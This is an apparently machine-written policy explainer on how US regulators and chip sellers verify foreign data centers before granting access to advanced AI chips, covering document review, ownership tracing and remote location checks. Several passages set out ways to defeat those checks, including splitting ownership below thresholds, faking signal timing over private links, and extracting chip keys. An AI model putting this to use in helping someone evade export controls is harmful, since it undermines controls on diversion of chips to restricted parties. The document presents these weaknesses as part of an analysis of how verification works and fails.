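# Documents, remote checks and site visits: verifying foreign AI developers and cloud customers before granting access

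## What a regulator must know before granting access

A pre-access audit is a check on a foreign company before it receives advanced AI chips, rents large amounts of computing power or starts using a restricted AI model. The company describes itself in an application, and someone must decide how much of that description to accept without checking. Most of the relevant law is American, because the United States controls the most important chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, runs export controls, which govern what companies may send abroad and what foreign buyers may then do with it. For many controlled items, the seller must first get a license, which is BIS's permission for a particular transaction. The seller also does much of the checking, since BIS expects it to know its customer and forbids it to avoid the license rules by deliberately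 ignoring information about that customer.

From here on, the example is an invented applicant, a cloud company in Malaysia that wants 4,000 Nvidia H200 chips for a data center near its headquarters and plans to rent them to AI developers in other countries. The plan is ordinary, but the sale needs a license because BIS has treated Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil as having an elevated risk of diversion since November 2026, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

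Diversion means passing controlled chips or computing power to a user or place that BIS did not authorize. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million advanced chips went to China in breach of the controls in 2025, according to Scripps News' *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show*. Even specialists have only a rough idea of the scale, since the top of that range is more than five times the bottom.

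BIS most wants to keep out companies from Macau and the 22 members of Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. A company is restricted if it, or its ultimate parent (the company at the top of its chain of ownership), has its headquarters in one of these places. A Chinese firm's subsidiary in Kuala Lumpur is therefore restricted. BIS confirmed this reading in May 2026, after some confusion in the industry (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026).

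BIS measures the power of a chip by its total processing performance (TPP). Under the formula in BIS (2023), one takes the chip's peak rate of multiply-and-add operations in trillions per second, doubles it, and multiplies by the number of bits in the numbers it works on:

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-and-add operations per second) × (bits per number)

A chip that performs 150 trillion such operations a second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 2 × 150 × 16 = 4,800, the threshold for the most tightly controlled class of data center chips. A chip with high performance for its silicon area can enter the class at 1,600. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of separate chips. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), drawing on TechCrunch, equates 12 million TPP with about 750 H100 or H200 chips, or roughly 16,000 per chip. Institute for Progress' *Should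 the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) places both chips at almost ten times the control threshold, which fits the lower threshold of 1,600.

The applicant's 4,000 chips come to about 64 million TPP. The November 2026 rule requires a license to provide restricted companies with more than 12 million TPP of computing power. The applicant could pass that threshold by renting a fifth of its chips to one Chinese developer.

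### Owning chips, renting them, using a model

A foreign company can get hold of advanced computing in three ways, and they differ in whether anyone can undo the decision later.

A foreign company can own the chips. Once 4,000 H200s are in Malaysia, for example, BIS can penalize the owner, refuse further shipments or put the company on the Entity List, its list of foreign parties that need a license for listed items, but the chips will keep working. BIS now treats a later switch to a prohibited use as a new transfer that needs its permission, which gives it legal but not physical control over the hardware.

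A company barred from buying advanced chips may still be able to rent them through remote access, which WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes as using the computing power of chips in another company's data center without receiving the chips themselves. For years this was a way around the export controls. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside its rules, since nothing was shipped to the customer, and restricted companies rented chips in Southeast Asia that they could not buy. Alex Capri, a lecturer at the National University of Singapore, compared them in a Scripps News report to a driver who is barred from buying a Ferrari and rents one instead. The data center's operator can end such an arrangement by closing the customer's account, but the customer keeps whatever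 it has already trained and downloaded.

It can also use a restricted model that runs on the developer's own servers, and the developer can close that account too. But the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are files. Once the developer hands them over, anyone who has them can copy them, and nobody can reliably recall the copies.

A mistake about chips or weights is therefore nearly permanent, so the regulator has to check the applicant before handing them over. With rented computing power or a hosted model, it can do some of the checking after use has begun. The Malaysian applicant complicates this because it would own chips and rent them to other companies. BIS cannot close a renter's account, so it depends on the applicant to notice bad customers and be willing to cut them off. BIS therefore has to judge the applicant's honesty before the chips ship, even though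 the customers' access can be revoked later.

The US began regulating these kinds of access at different times. In October 2022 BIS restricted exports of advanced chips and supercomputer parts to China. A year later it introduced TPP, widened the list of countries and added the test of where a company or its ultimate parent is headquartered. BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) created an approval for trusted foreign data centers. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 required licenses worldwide for the weights of the most advanced closed models and, with exceptions for allies, for advanced chips, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips*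 (2026) describes President Trump's decision in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell the H200 to China in exchange for a payment to the US government. In January 2026 BIS began to consider such sales case by case. The remote-access rule of November 2026 formally repealed the Diffusion Rule, including its control on weights, and extended the remaining controls from shipping chips to renting them out.

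### The claims to check

BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gives sellers the fullest official list of what to ask a chip buyer. The list and the later rules together reduce to six claims.

**The company exists.** BIS suggests that sellers ask a new customer for its business license and check its date of incorporation, looking especially closely at companies founded after October 2022, when the controls began. Other warning signs are a residential address with no other site for the chips, an office address that belongs to a law firm or virtual office, and little or no online presence.

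**Its owners are who it says they are.** For the Malaysian applicant, this claim can decide the outcome. If its ultimate parent were American, the sale would be exempt from the new license requirement for Malaysia, provided the supplier filed monthly reports. If its owners were Malaysian, BIS would review the application case by case. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) kept a presumption of denial for companies outside China that have a Chinese parent.

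Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company much like the applicant, shows how hard the question can be. According to the business filings described in Khaleej Times' *What is Megaspeed?* (2026), it began in 2015 as 7Road International, took its present name in March 2023 and is wholly owned by Swiftdata, a Singapore company formed in October 2023. The same two Singapore citizens are the only listed officers of both companies. Megaspeed's assets rose from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024. A seller who checked only the date of incorporation would have approved Megaspeed, because it is seven years older than the controls. Checking its parent's age and how fast it grew would have raised more concern.

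7Road was an offshoot of a Chinese gaming company, and Scripps News reports that corporate filings connect Megaspeed's subsidiaries with the Chinese company Alibaba, including through pledged collateral. A lender can have influence that a chart of shareholders doesn't show. US officials suspect Megaspeed of passing chips to Chinese buyers. The company denies this and said in a statement that on-site inspections by BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had found no evidence of violations (Hindustan Times, *Nvidia business partner Megaspeed denies ‘illegal transfer of AI chips’ to China*, 2026). Singapore is still investigating the company.

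**The chips will be where the applicant says.** BIS asks for the delivery address, the installation address and written confirmation that the data center has the equipment to run the servers. Checking power, cooling and floor space is useful because a building without enough electricity for 4,000 chips cannot be their real destination. The chips must also stay at the stated location for years after the regulator decides.

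**The chips will be secure.** Security here means locks, guards and the software that controls who can log in. According to Export Compliance Daily (2024), the 2024 approval program could require operators to describe their safeguards and customers, and the host government had to give assurances too. One difficulty is that, as Mondaq notes, different parties may own a data center's building, guard it, own the chips, run the software security and use the computing power. If the applicant leases its hall, part of the security it promises depends on its landlord.

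**The final users are known and permitted.** The applicant may not have signed most of its customers when it applies, so the regulator is partly judging its know-your-customer (KYC) procedure, which the company uses to establish who a customer is, who owns or controls it and what it will do with the product. For H200 sales to China, BIS asks for a description of the buyer's KYC measures and a list of remote users from China and seven other places. A listed user may still be an intermediary for someone else. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) gives the example of a customer outside the restricted countries that trains or supplies models for someone inside them.

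**The use is acceptable.** BIS is most concerned about training AI models that could support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. No method can confirm, before access is granted, what a customer will do afterwards. An auditor can only test whether the stated use is plausible, for instance by checking whether the size of the order fits the customer's line of business.

### Three methods of checking

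Documentary review means checking an applicant through its own documents or those of third parties such as company registries and banks. A remote check is done from a distance, by taking technical measurements, using live video or examining the applicant's systems. It is unrelated to remote access, which means renting chips over a network. An on-site inspection is a visit in person by officials or auditors, and BIS calls its own visits end-use checks. Each method suits some claims better than others.

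| Claim | Method best suited to it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The company exists | Documentary review | Public registries hold records that the applicant does not keep |
| Who owns and controls it | Documentary review | Ownership leaves a legal trail, though informal control may not |
| Where the chips will be | On-site inspection, then remote checks | A visitor can count chips on one day; repeated remote checks can show whether they stay |
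| How they are secured | On-site inspection, with remote checks of login controls | Guards, doors and staff habits are hard to judge from a distance |
| Who the final users are | Documentary review, then remote checks | Customer files give names; system logs record which accounts use the chips |
| What they will do | Remote check once use begins | Before access there is only a stated intention |

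The table reflects two properties of evidence, how independent it is of the applicant and how hard it is to fake. A certificate that the applicant signs about itself is weak on both. Other evidence can be strong on one and weak on the other. An extract from a company registry comes from a government, but the registry may simply have recorded what the company told it. An attestation, a cryptographically signed statement by a chip about its identity or the software it runs, comes from a machine inside the applicant's own building, but the applicant cannot easily forge the signature. A visit lets inspectors gather evidence for themselves, but they see one place on one day, and an applicant with enough warning can prepare it.

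BIS has applied both ideas to the chips themselves. Before an H200 shipment leaves for China, an outside laboratory in the United States must confirm that the chips perform as the exporter described. The laboratory must have no financial interest in any party to the sale, and BIS says this independence makes its results more trustworthy than those of an in-house test. The laboratory may test a sample instead of every chip, but it must pick the sample itself. This guards against faking, since an exporter who picked the sample could submit a few chips that met the limits and ship others that did not.

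BIS has been much less specific about how to check claims about the buyer. It requires certifications and supporting data for those H200 sales and reserves the right to confirm them by "any methods it deems appropriate". In its advice to sellers, BIS recommends, but does not require, visiting the data center or having certified independent auditors confirm the data center's written statements.

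## Documents: what applicants must submit and what papers can prove

In November 2026, BIS became more specific about buyers that rent out computing power. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a company that sells advanced chips to a foreign data center to collect information about the data center's customers, and BIS counts a refusal to supply it against the sale. Because this is an interim final rule, it took effect when BIS published it on November 19, but the public can comment until January 19, 2027.

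### The November 2026 rule

The rule's main provision is a new section, 744.24, of the Export Administration Regulations, BIS's rulebook. A seller needs a license to send advanced chips, or servers containing them, to a foreign data center if it knows that the data center gives or will give restricted companies access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP. "Knowledge" in these regulations includes awareness of a high probability, so a seller with strong suspicions may need a license even if it never confirmed them. BIS decides license applications case by case.

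Reaching the threshold takes far fewer newer chips than H200s, which have 15,832 TPP each. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that 334 of Nvidia's B200s or 223 B300s are enough. An operator could therefore cross the threshold just by upgrading. If the Malaysian applicant rented 300 H200s to a Chinese developer, the developer would have access to about 4.7 million TPP. Replacing them one for one with B300s would raise that to 16.2 million.

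TPP measures how fast chips can work, not how much computing they do. As the threshold is worded, a customer that rented 700 H200s for a year would stay below it, while one that rented 800 for a week would exceed it with about one forty-fifth of the computing. An operator that bills by the chip-hour therefore can't tell from its invoices whether a customer has exceeded the threshold. It has to know how many chips each customer could use at once.

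Splitting the chips between buildings doesn't avoid the license requirement if the buildings are linked. As Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) explains, BIS counts "linked" data centers together, which are those that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data over a physical or digital network. Suppose the applicant gave one Chinese customer 400 H200s in Kuala Lumpur and another 400 in Johor. Each site would provide 6.3 million TPP, but if the sites were linked, the total of 12.7 million would need a license.

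The firm finds it unclear whether an operator must also add up the chips it rents to separate restricted customers. If BIS counts each customer separately, the applicant could rent most of its data center to five Chinese companies, 700 H200s each, without reaching the threshold. It would exceed the threshold with the second customer if BIS adds them together.

BIS exempts computing power used only for commercial recommender systems, such as the software that picks which products an online shopper sees, if the exporter reports the arrangement. The same chips can train a language model, so the exemption depends on a statement about how they are used, which is the kind of statement that is hardest to confirm with documents.

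The licensing duty also continues after the sale. If the applicant had no Chinese customers when it bought its chips but took on a large one a year later, it would need its own license. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that this applies even to an owner that had no part in the original export. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) says that when a sale needs no license, the seller must warn the buyer about this duty. The warning makes it harder for the buyer to claim later that it didn't know.

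Data centers that were already providing a "significant volume" of computing power to restricted companies have 90 days to get a license. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer puts the deadline at February 17, 2027, and points out that operators must have the license by then, not just have applied for it. An operator therefore has to trace its customers' owners, apply and get a decision from BIS within the 90 days. BIS did not define "significant volume" for this purpose, though WilmerHale thinks it probably meant the 12 million threshold.

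BIS has also reinterpreted its older control on exports to companies with a restricted parent. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) dates that control to November 17, 2023. The regulation refers to exports "for" such a company, and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes BIS's new position that this always included chips for a data center where a restricted company uses more than half of the computing power. A small operator with 600 H200s that rents 400 of them to a Chinese company is well below 12 million TPP but exceeds the one-half threshold.

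BIS advises companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. To find out whether they broke it, companies would have to review three years of customer files and work out each customer's share of the chips. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past arrangements contestable, and those claims are hard to reconcile with BIS's earlier advice that providing computing capacity was a service outside its rules.

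Law firms differ on whether the United Arab Emirates is among the countries that newly need a license for advanced chips. BIS's summary lists five countries, not including the UAE, and Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), WilmerHale and Morrison Foerster give the same five. Holland & Knight adds the UAE, with an exception for deals that involve only certain preapproved entities. BIS's preamble also supports the list of five, but a summary can omit a provision for a single country. The UAE's position had also changed in July, when the Commerce Department made it possible for the UAE government to receive AI chips without a license (Hawkins, 2026, *Commerce loosens export curbs on UAE, teeing up more high-tech sales*). A seller to the UAE needs to work from the amended section 742.6, which sets the country requirements, not from the summaries.

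### Who relies on whom

Under a note to section 744.24, BIS expects the seller to obtain "sufficient information" about the data center's KYC checks, including whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls any of the data center's customers. The seller must also keep this information and be able to give it to BIS. If the data center can't or won't provide enough, BIS treats that as a red flag that the seller must resolve before going ahead. A seller that doesn't resolve it is presumed to know of a prohibited use, and so needs a license.

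BIS therefore relies on the seller, the seller on the data center's checks, and the data center largely on what its customers tell it. The chain can be longer, because the rule also covers customers that train or supply models for restricted companies. Suppose a Singapore developer rents 1,000 of the applicant's chips and uses them to train a model for a client in Shenzhen. The developer fills in a form for the applicant, the applicant describes its checks to the server supplier, and the supplier keeps a file for BIS. Only the developer has dealt with the client directly, and everyone else has to rely on documents. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects that operators may have to rewrite their contracts to get even this information.

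There is a good case for organizing the checks this way, because BIS could not examine every tenant of every data center, whereas a supplier already deals with the operator and can refuse to ship. The presumption also gives the operator a strong reason to answer the supplier's questions. Before the rule, an operator could avoid having to report awkward facts to its supplier by not questioning its customers. Now it can be refused the chips if it knows too little about them.

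But the presumption applies to missing answers, so it doesn't catch false ones. An operator that admits it can't tell who is behind one of its customers may lose a shipment, while one that invents complete ownership records leaves the seller with no refusal to explain. The seller must still act on signs that the records are false, but both companies earn money if it finds none. BIS has assigned the checks to the companies best placed to do them, but those companies lose business when a check finds a problem.

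How much this matters depends on whether BIS reviews the file before the chips ship. It will review the Malaysian applicant's file, because that sale needs a license whoever the customers are. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) counts about 40 countries where this was already true before the rule added five more. A sale to a Japanese data center with no declared restricted customers needs no license, so the seller's file may be the only check, and BIS may not see it unless it opens an investigation.

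### Doubts about BIS's authority

BIS may not have the legal power to do all of this. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets it regulate exports, reexports and transfers of items within a foreign country, but an operator can rent out chips it already has without moving them. BIS responds that switching the chips to a prohibited use is itself a transfer.

WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would extend the 2018 law to cloud computing, apparently because BIS thought it needed the legislation. The House passed the bill by a large majority in January 2026, according to Li in *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*, but it had not become law when BIS issued the rule. If the Senate doesn't pass the bill before this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

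The rule's requirements for chip sellers look safer in court than its requirements for data center operators. A seller that ships chips to a data center is exporting in the ordinary sense, and BIS has long controlled exports according to what the buyer will do with the goods. An operator that merely takes on a new customer is not exporting in that sense. WilmerHale adds that BIS does not identify the prohibition that the 90-day licenses would lift. If a court narrowed the rule, the seller's duty to collect customer information would probably outlast the operator's duty to get a license. BIS would then have less control after a sale and would depend more on the documents it saw beforehand.

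The rule also leaves out data centers in the United States. National Law Review explains that chips installed there have not been exported, so section 744.24 does not cover a foreign company that rents them. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that US cloud providers, and the foreign companies that resell their services, identify each foreign customer and its owners and record details such as its address, means of payment and internet addresses. They would also have had to tell the government when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. In January 2025, before the department had issued a final rule, President Trump revoked the executive order behind the reporting of AI training. The November rule still doesn't require suppliers to ask an operator in Virginia who owns its tenants, as they must with an operator in Malaysia.

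### The January 2026 rule for H200s

BIS had already listed the documents required for one kind of sale, the export of H200-class chips to China. The Federal Register text includes the conditions below, which the exporter must show it meets. The conditions differ considerably in who can know whether each has been met.

| Condition | Who can know whether it is true |
|---|---|
| Production for China will not take foundry capacity from similar or more advanced chips for US users | The exporter and its foundry |
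| Total shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed 50 percent of shipments to US customers for use in the United States | The exporter, with customs records as a check |
| The transaction involves no prohibited user or use | Mainly the buyer |
| The buyer will use rigorous KYC procedures to keep out unauthorized remote users | Mainly the buyer |
| The chips have passed a test in the United States before export | The independent laboratory |

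The limit on shipments is the easiest of these to audit. If the exporter has shipped 600,000 H200s to US customers, it can ship up to 300,000 to China and Macau, and both numbers should appear in its accounts, its customers' accounts and the customs records. The KYC condition is much weaker as evidence because the exporter is vouching for how a company in China will treat people who have not yet asked to use the chips.

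BIS tries to strengthen the paperwork by requiring a list of intended remote users. The list covers China, Belarus, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela, including users whose ultimate parent is in one of these places, according to PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*. Names are more useful than a description of a procedure because BIS can look them up and easily recognize a later user who isn't on the list. But the list is narrower than the November rule. Katten's list of restricted countries includes Cambodia, so a Cambodian company counts toward the 12 million TPP but would not have to be listed as a remote user of a data center in China.

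The laboratory test is the only condition that doesn't depend on the exporter's or the buyer's word. But it tests only the chips, and nobody doubts that the buyer will receive H200s. Verifying the buyer's identity is harder, and the test doesn't help with that.

### Tracing ownership to the top

To find an applicant's ultimate parent, a checker starts with the company registry's record of the applicant's shareholders. If a shareholder is a company, the checker gets that company's record from its registry, and continues upward until the chain reaches individuals, a government or a company whose shares are too widely spread for anyone to control it. The companies in the chain may be registered in different countries, and some registries don't publish shareholders. The checker also has to find out where the company at the top has its headquarters, which may not be where it is registered.

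Reviewers must then judge from the shareholdings who owns the applicant, and the answer depends on how they count. Suppose a Chinese company owns 60 percent of a Singapore holding company, which owns 60 percent of the Malaysian applicant. The Chinese company controls the applicant and is its ultimate parent, because it can outvote the holding company's other shareholders, and the holding company can outvote the applicant's other shareholders. Multiplying the two stakes, however, gives the Chinese company an indirect stake of only 36 percent.

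US regulators set different ownership thresholds. Banks must identify every individual who directly or indirectly owns at least 25 percent of a corporate customer, plus one person with significant responsibility for running it, as Holland & Knight's *FinCEN Proposes Changes To Customer Due Diligence Requirements For Financial Institutions* (2026) explains. BIS's rule applies to companies owned 50 percent or more, directly or indirectly, by one or more parties on the Entity List and some other US lists, according to Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash*. The rule is suspended until January 10, 2027, under BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026).

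Fixed ownership thresholds are easy to apply, but applicants can easily arrange their ownership to stay below them. If five Chinese investors each held 20 percent of the applicant, none would reach the 25 percent threshold that banks use, and a bank would have to record only the manager. BIS's 50 percent rule would add the five stakes together, but only if the investors were on one of the lists. The test of the ultimate parent might not identify them either, because no single company would be at the top.

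The November rule partly deals with this by requiring sellers to collect more information than they need to decide whether a license is required. The license requirement depends on where a company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. But the seller must collect information on any direct or indirect ownership or control by people in restricted countries, and the passage gives no minimum share. BIS says it wants to stop companies from avoiding the rule "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs". All five investors should therefore appear in the seller's file, even if none of them is a parent.

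Control is harder to document than ownership. It can come from a right to appoint directors, an agreement on how to vote, a large loan or a single customer that provides most of the revenue. Some of this is in public filings, such as the record of pledged collateral that connected Megaspeed's subsidiaries with Alibaba. The rest is in private contracts, which a checker will see only if the applicant hands them over. A regulator can ask the applicant to sign a statement that it has disclosed all such agreements. This won't reveal a hidden agreement, but an applicant that signs while hiding one has made a false statement to the government, which is usually easier to prove than illegal control.

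### Remote and in-person proof of identity

Ownership records lead to the names of people, and someone has to check that these people exist and are involved. The usual American reference is *Digital Identity Guidelines*, or SP 800-63-4, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2025. It divides identity checks into establishing which person someone claims to be, checking that the evidence is genuine and matches a reliable source, and checking that it belongs to the person presenting it.

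The guidelines have three levels of assurance. A person can reach either of the lower two remotely, for instance by photographing a passport and then taking a live picture that software compares with the passport photo. For the highest level, the person has to go to a supervised site, meet a trained agent and give a biometric sample such as a fingerprint or facial image.

In-person checks are mainly useful against forgery. An agent can tilt a passport under a light and compare the photograph with the applicant's face. A remote system receives only data, and a fraudster may be able to feed it a prepared video in place of the live camera feed. NIST added requirements on such attacks and on deepfakes in the 2025 edition of its digital identity guidelines. Foreign passports are harder to verify by either method because an American supplier usually has no direct access to the issuing government's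 records.

Even the highest level of identity check establishes only who a person is. A company that wants to hide its owner can pay a real Malaysian citizen to act as director, and that director will pass any identity check because the passport is genuine. Front companies often work this way. Sending every shareholder to a supervised site therefore makes little sense. In-person proof is more useful for the few people who sign the application, whom a prosecutor might later need to find, and for those who will control the data center's administrator accounts.

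### Comparing records

Documents are most useful when a checker compares them. An applicant can easily write a false statement, but it has to agree with records that other people made for their own reasons. A checker could test the Malaysian applicant's statements as follows.

| Applicant's statement | Records to compare | A mismatch that would matter |
|---|---|---|
| All 4,000 H200s will go to its data center | Supplier's invoices and serial numbers, Malaysian customs entries | The supplier shipped 500 eight-chip servers but customs recorded 300 |
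| The building can run them | Contract and bills from the electricity company | A supply of 2 megawatts for servers that need about 5 |
| Its Malaysian founders control it | Registry extracts, records of loans and collateral | A Chinese company holds the founders' shares as security |
| It has 40 independent customers | Bank receipts, the customers' own registry entries | One bank account pays for 30 of them |

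An eight-chip H200 server can draw about 10 kilowatts, so 500 servers need about 5 megawatts before cooling. BIS's idea of a large data center has changed considerably. In May 2025, National Law Review notes, the agency directed sellers' attention to data centers above 10 megawatts. The applicant's chips would probably fall below that threshold even with cooling, yet they have more than five times the computing power at which the November rule begins to apply.

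A mismatch gives the checker a specific question to ask, but it doesn't prove diversion. The 200 missing servers might be in a warehouse, or a customs clerk might have entered the wrong number. An applicant with an innocent explanation should be able to document it quickly.

Records from third parties are stronger evidence than the applicant's own because the third party usually gains nothing if the application succeeds, and it often made the record before anyone knew that a regulator would want it. An applicant can invent a customer list in an afternoon, but to fake a year of electricity bills it has to forge another company's documents. One call to that company would expose the forgery, but the checker has to make the call. The checker should also get bank statements directly from the bank, because an applicant who forwards one as a PDF has had the chance to edit it.

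The third party also needs its own source. A commercial database may have copied an owner's name from the registry, which copied it from a form that the company filled in. All three records would then agree, but they would rest on the company's unsupported statement. American banks could face the same problem. Holland & Knight reports that the Treasury Department's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network proposed in November 2026 to let banks get ownership details from third parties instead of from the customer, as long as the customer certifies that the details are accurate. That would save work, but it would add independent evidence only if the third party had identified the owners itself.

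Foreign governments hold some of the best records. A US supplier can't demand entries from Malaysian customs, and BIS depends on Malaysia's cooperation to get them. Two recent changes may help. According to The Vanguard USA, Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centers there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. Operators would supply the figures, but Malaysian officials could check them against customs entries and electricity bills. BIS has also warned that it may impose measures such as import restrictions or new license requirements on countries that tolerate evasion, which gives those governments a reason to share what they find.

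Comparing records cannot reliably show where the chips are now. A customs entry may prove that 500 servers entered Malaysia on March 3. If smugglers take 200 of them out on March 20, they will not file an export declaration, and the March 3 entry will stay the same. Documents about a company's founding or legal owners are more reliable, because these facts rarely change and any change usually produces a new record.

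Documents prove even less about what the chips are used for. A customer that rents 1,000 chips for drug research would sign the same contract and pay the same invoices if it used them to train a model for a military laboratory. Monthly electricity bills can show that a hall of servers has gone idle, but they record only total consumption, and older, unrestricted chips could use just as much power.

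## Remote technical checks on chips, data centers and workloads

Customs records can show that 500 servers entered Malaysia in March. To check remotely in June whether they are still there, a regulator has to measure how quickly the chips reply to a signal, identify what software they run, measure how much electricity the building uses or view camera footage from the server hall. Most of these checks require chips that are already running, which makes them difficult to use before access is granted.

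### Location from signal delay

The best-developed remote check relies on the speed of light. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back, and the server times the round trip. Since the signal had to travel both ways, the chip can be no farther away than

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

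Light in optical fiber travels at about 200,000 km per second, two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. If a server sends a request to a chip and gets the reply 10 milliseconds later, the chip is at most 200,000 × 0.010 ÷ 2 = 1,000 km away. *Reactive Constraint-Based Geolocation of Internet Hosts* (2026) applies the same limit, 100 km per millisecond of round-trip time, to test claims about where computers on the internet are.

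If the landmark server is in Kuala Lumpur, a chip in Shenzhen, about 2,500 km away, would need at least 25 milliseconds to reply. A 10-millisecond reply would therefore rule out all of China. It would not rule out Cambodia, which is also restricted and whose coast is less than 900 km away. Each server's measurement places the chip inside a circle around that server, so with several servers, the chip must be where all the circles overlap.

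A fast reply proves that a chip is close, because no signal can travel faster than light, but a slow reply doesn't prove that it is far away. The owner may have held the reply back or sent it by a roundabout route, or the network may just be slow. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), gives an average round trip of about 356 milliseconds between Seoul and Shanghai and 349 between Seoul and Bratislava, although Bratislava is roughly nine times as far away. A late reply is therefore a reason to try again and then investigate, not to accuse the owner of smuggling.

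Some designs get smaller circles by assuming that signals travel at typical public internet speeds, which are well below the physical limit. A smuggler can defeat those estimates by leasing a private fiber line, which is more direct and has no congestion. IAPS put the cost of a line between Kaliningrad in Russia and Gdansk in Poland at roughly $7,800 to $117,000 a month, which a large smuggling operation could afford. A private fiber line can't defeat circles based on the physical limit, but that limit assumes the signal travels through glass. Radio signals in air travel at almost 300,000 km per second, so against an opponent with microwave or satellite links, the circle for a 10-millisecond round trip should have a radius of 1,500 km.

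GPS would be far more precise, but IAPS notes that someone can fake its signals with about $200 of equipment, and indoor reception is poor. Landmark servers are harder to fool, though an attacker who took over enough of them could report false times. In one experiment IAPS describes, controlling a third of the servers moved the estimated location by about 700 km.

### Errors in recent tests

Accuracy depends mainly on how close the servers are to the machine being located. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, tried to locate rented AI chips (GPUs). With 30 public servers, the test could narrow the location of one machine only to a circle with a radius of 3,168 km. The provider said this machine was in Sofia. The test correctly rejected 9 of 11 false locations, including New York and Mumbai, but could not rule out Reykjavik.

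Results were much better with RIPE Atlas, a worldwide network of small measurement devices. The device nearest to an Nvidia B200 got a reply in 0.79 milliseconds, which meant the chip was within 79 km of it. Together, the measurements placed the chip within 44 km of the data center the provider had named and ruled out all 11 false locations. The error was up to 270 km for an older V100, which had no device so near, but the test again rejected all 11 false locations.

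With an error of 44 km, a check can distinguish Malaysia from China, but not two halls in different parts of Kuala Lumpur, or Johor from Singapore. The measuring devices also introduce errors. One device in the B200 test reported a physically impossible time, apparently because its registered location was wrong, and Alpay and Alpay discarded it. *Reactive Constraint-Based Geolocation of Internet Hosts* allows a margin of 50 to 300 km for such mistakes before counting a claimed location as impossible.

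As far as anyone knows, the companies renting out these GPUs were not trying to hide them. The figures therefore show only how well the method measures an honest owner's chips, and a regulator also needs to know how well it works when an owner is trying to hide chips.

### Which chip replied

Timing shows where a reply came from but not which device sent it. The applicant could send its 4,000 H200s to Shenzhen and leave a small computer in Kuala Lumpur to reply for them, and every reply would arrive on time. The secret keys prevent this, provided they can't leave the chips. The small computer could not sign the random number itself, and forwarding it to Shenzhen for a signature would add at least 25 milliseconds. But if the applicant extracted the keys, it could load them onto the small computer and pass every check.

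The chip uses the same keys to sign its attestations. A verifier sends a fresh random number, so nobody can replay an old report, and checks the signature against the manufacturer's records. A valid report shows that a genuine H200 with approved software is running somewhere. This exposes replica servers with copied labels, but it doesn't show who owns the building or has access to it. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) makes this point about cloud computing generally and suggests that an outside body could certify the physical site.

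Attestation is also weaker when the suspect owns the chip. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) points out that Nvidia did not design the feature to withstand advanced attacks by people with physical access to the chip. Laboratory tools such as focused ion beams might be able to extract a key. That is probably too much trouble for one chip, and because each chip has a different key, a smuggler with 4,000 chips would have to do it 4,000 times. A government might still consider it worthwhile. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates software location checks as feasible soon, but says strongly tamper-resistant hardware still needs research.

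Tee and Happel propose to identify chips by tiny manufacturing differences instead. Their program makes a GPU's many processing units race to update a shared counter, and the order of their updates differs from chip to chip. The manufacturer would record each chip's results for many random starting numbers before selling it, and a verifier would later rerun the program with one of those numbers and compare the results. In tests on 24 H200s, a single run identified the right chip 98.8 percent of the time, and the better of two runs identified it every time.

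Even if single-run accuracy stayed at 98.8 percent with 4,000 chips, about 48 legitimate chips would fail each round. A bigger difficulty is that one run takes about 2.9 seconds, and Tee and Happel acknowledge that an owner who sped the program up could use the saved time to hide a signal's longer journey. Running it 1 percent faster would save 29 milliseconds, which is longer than a signal takes to get to Shenzhen and back.

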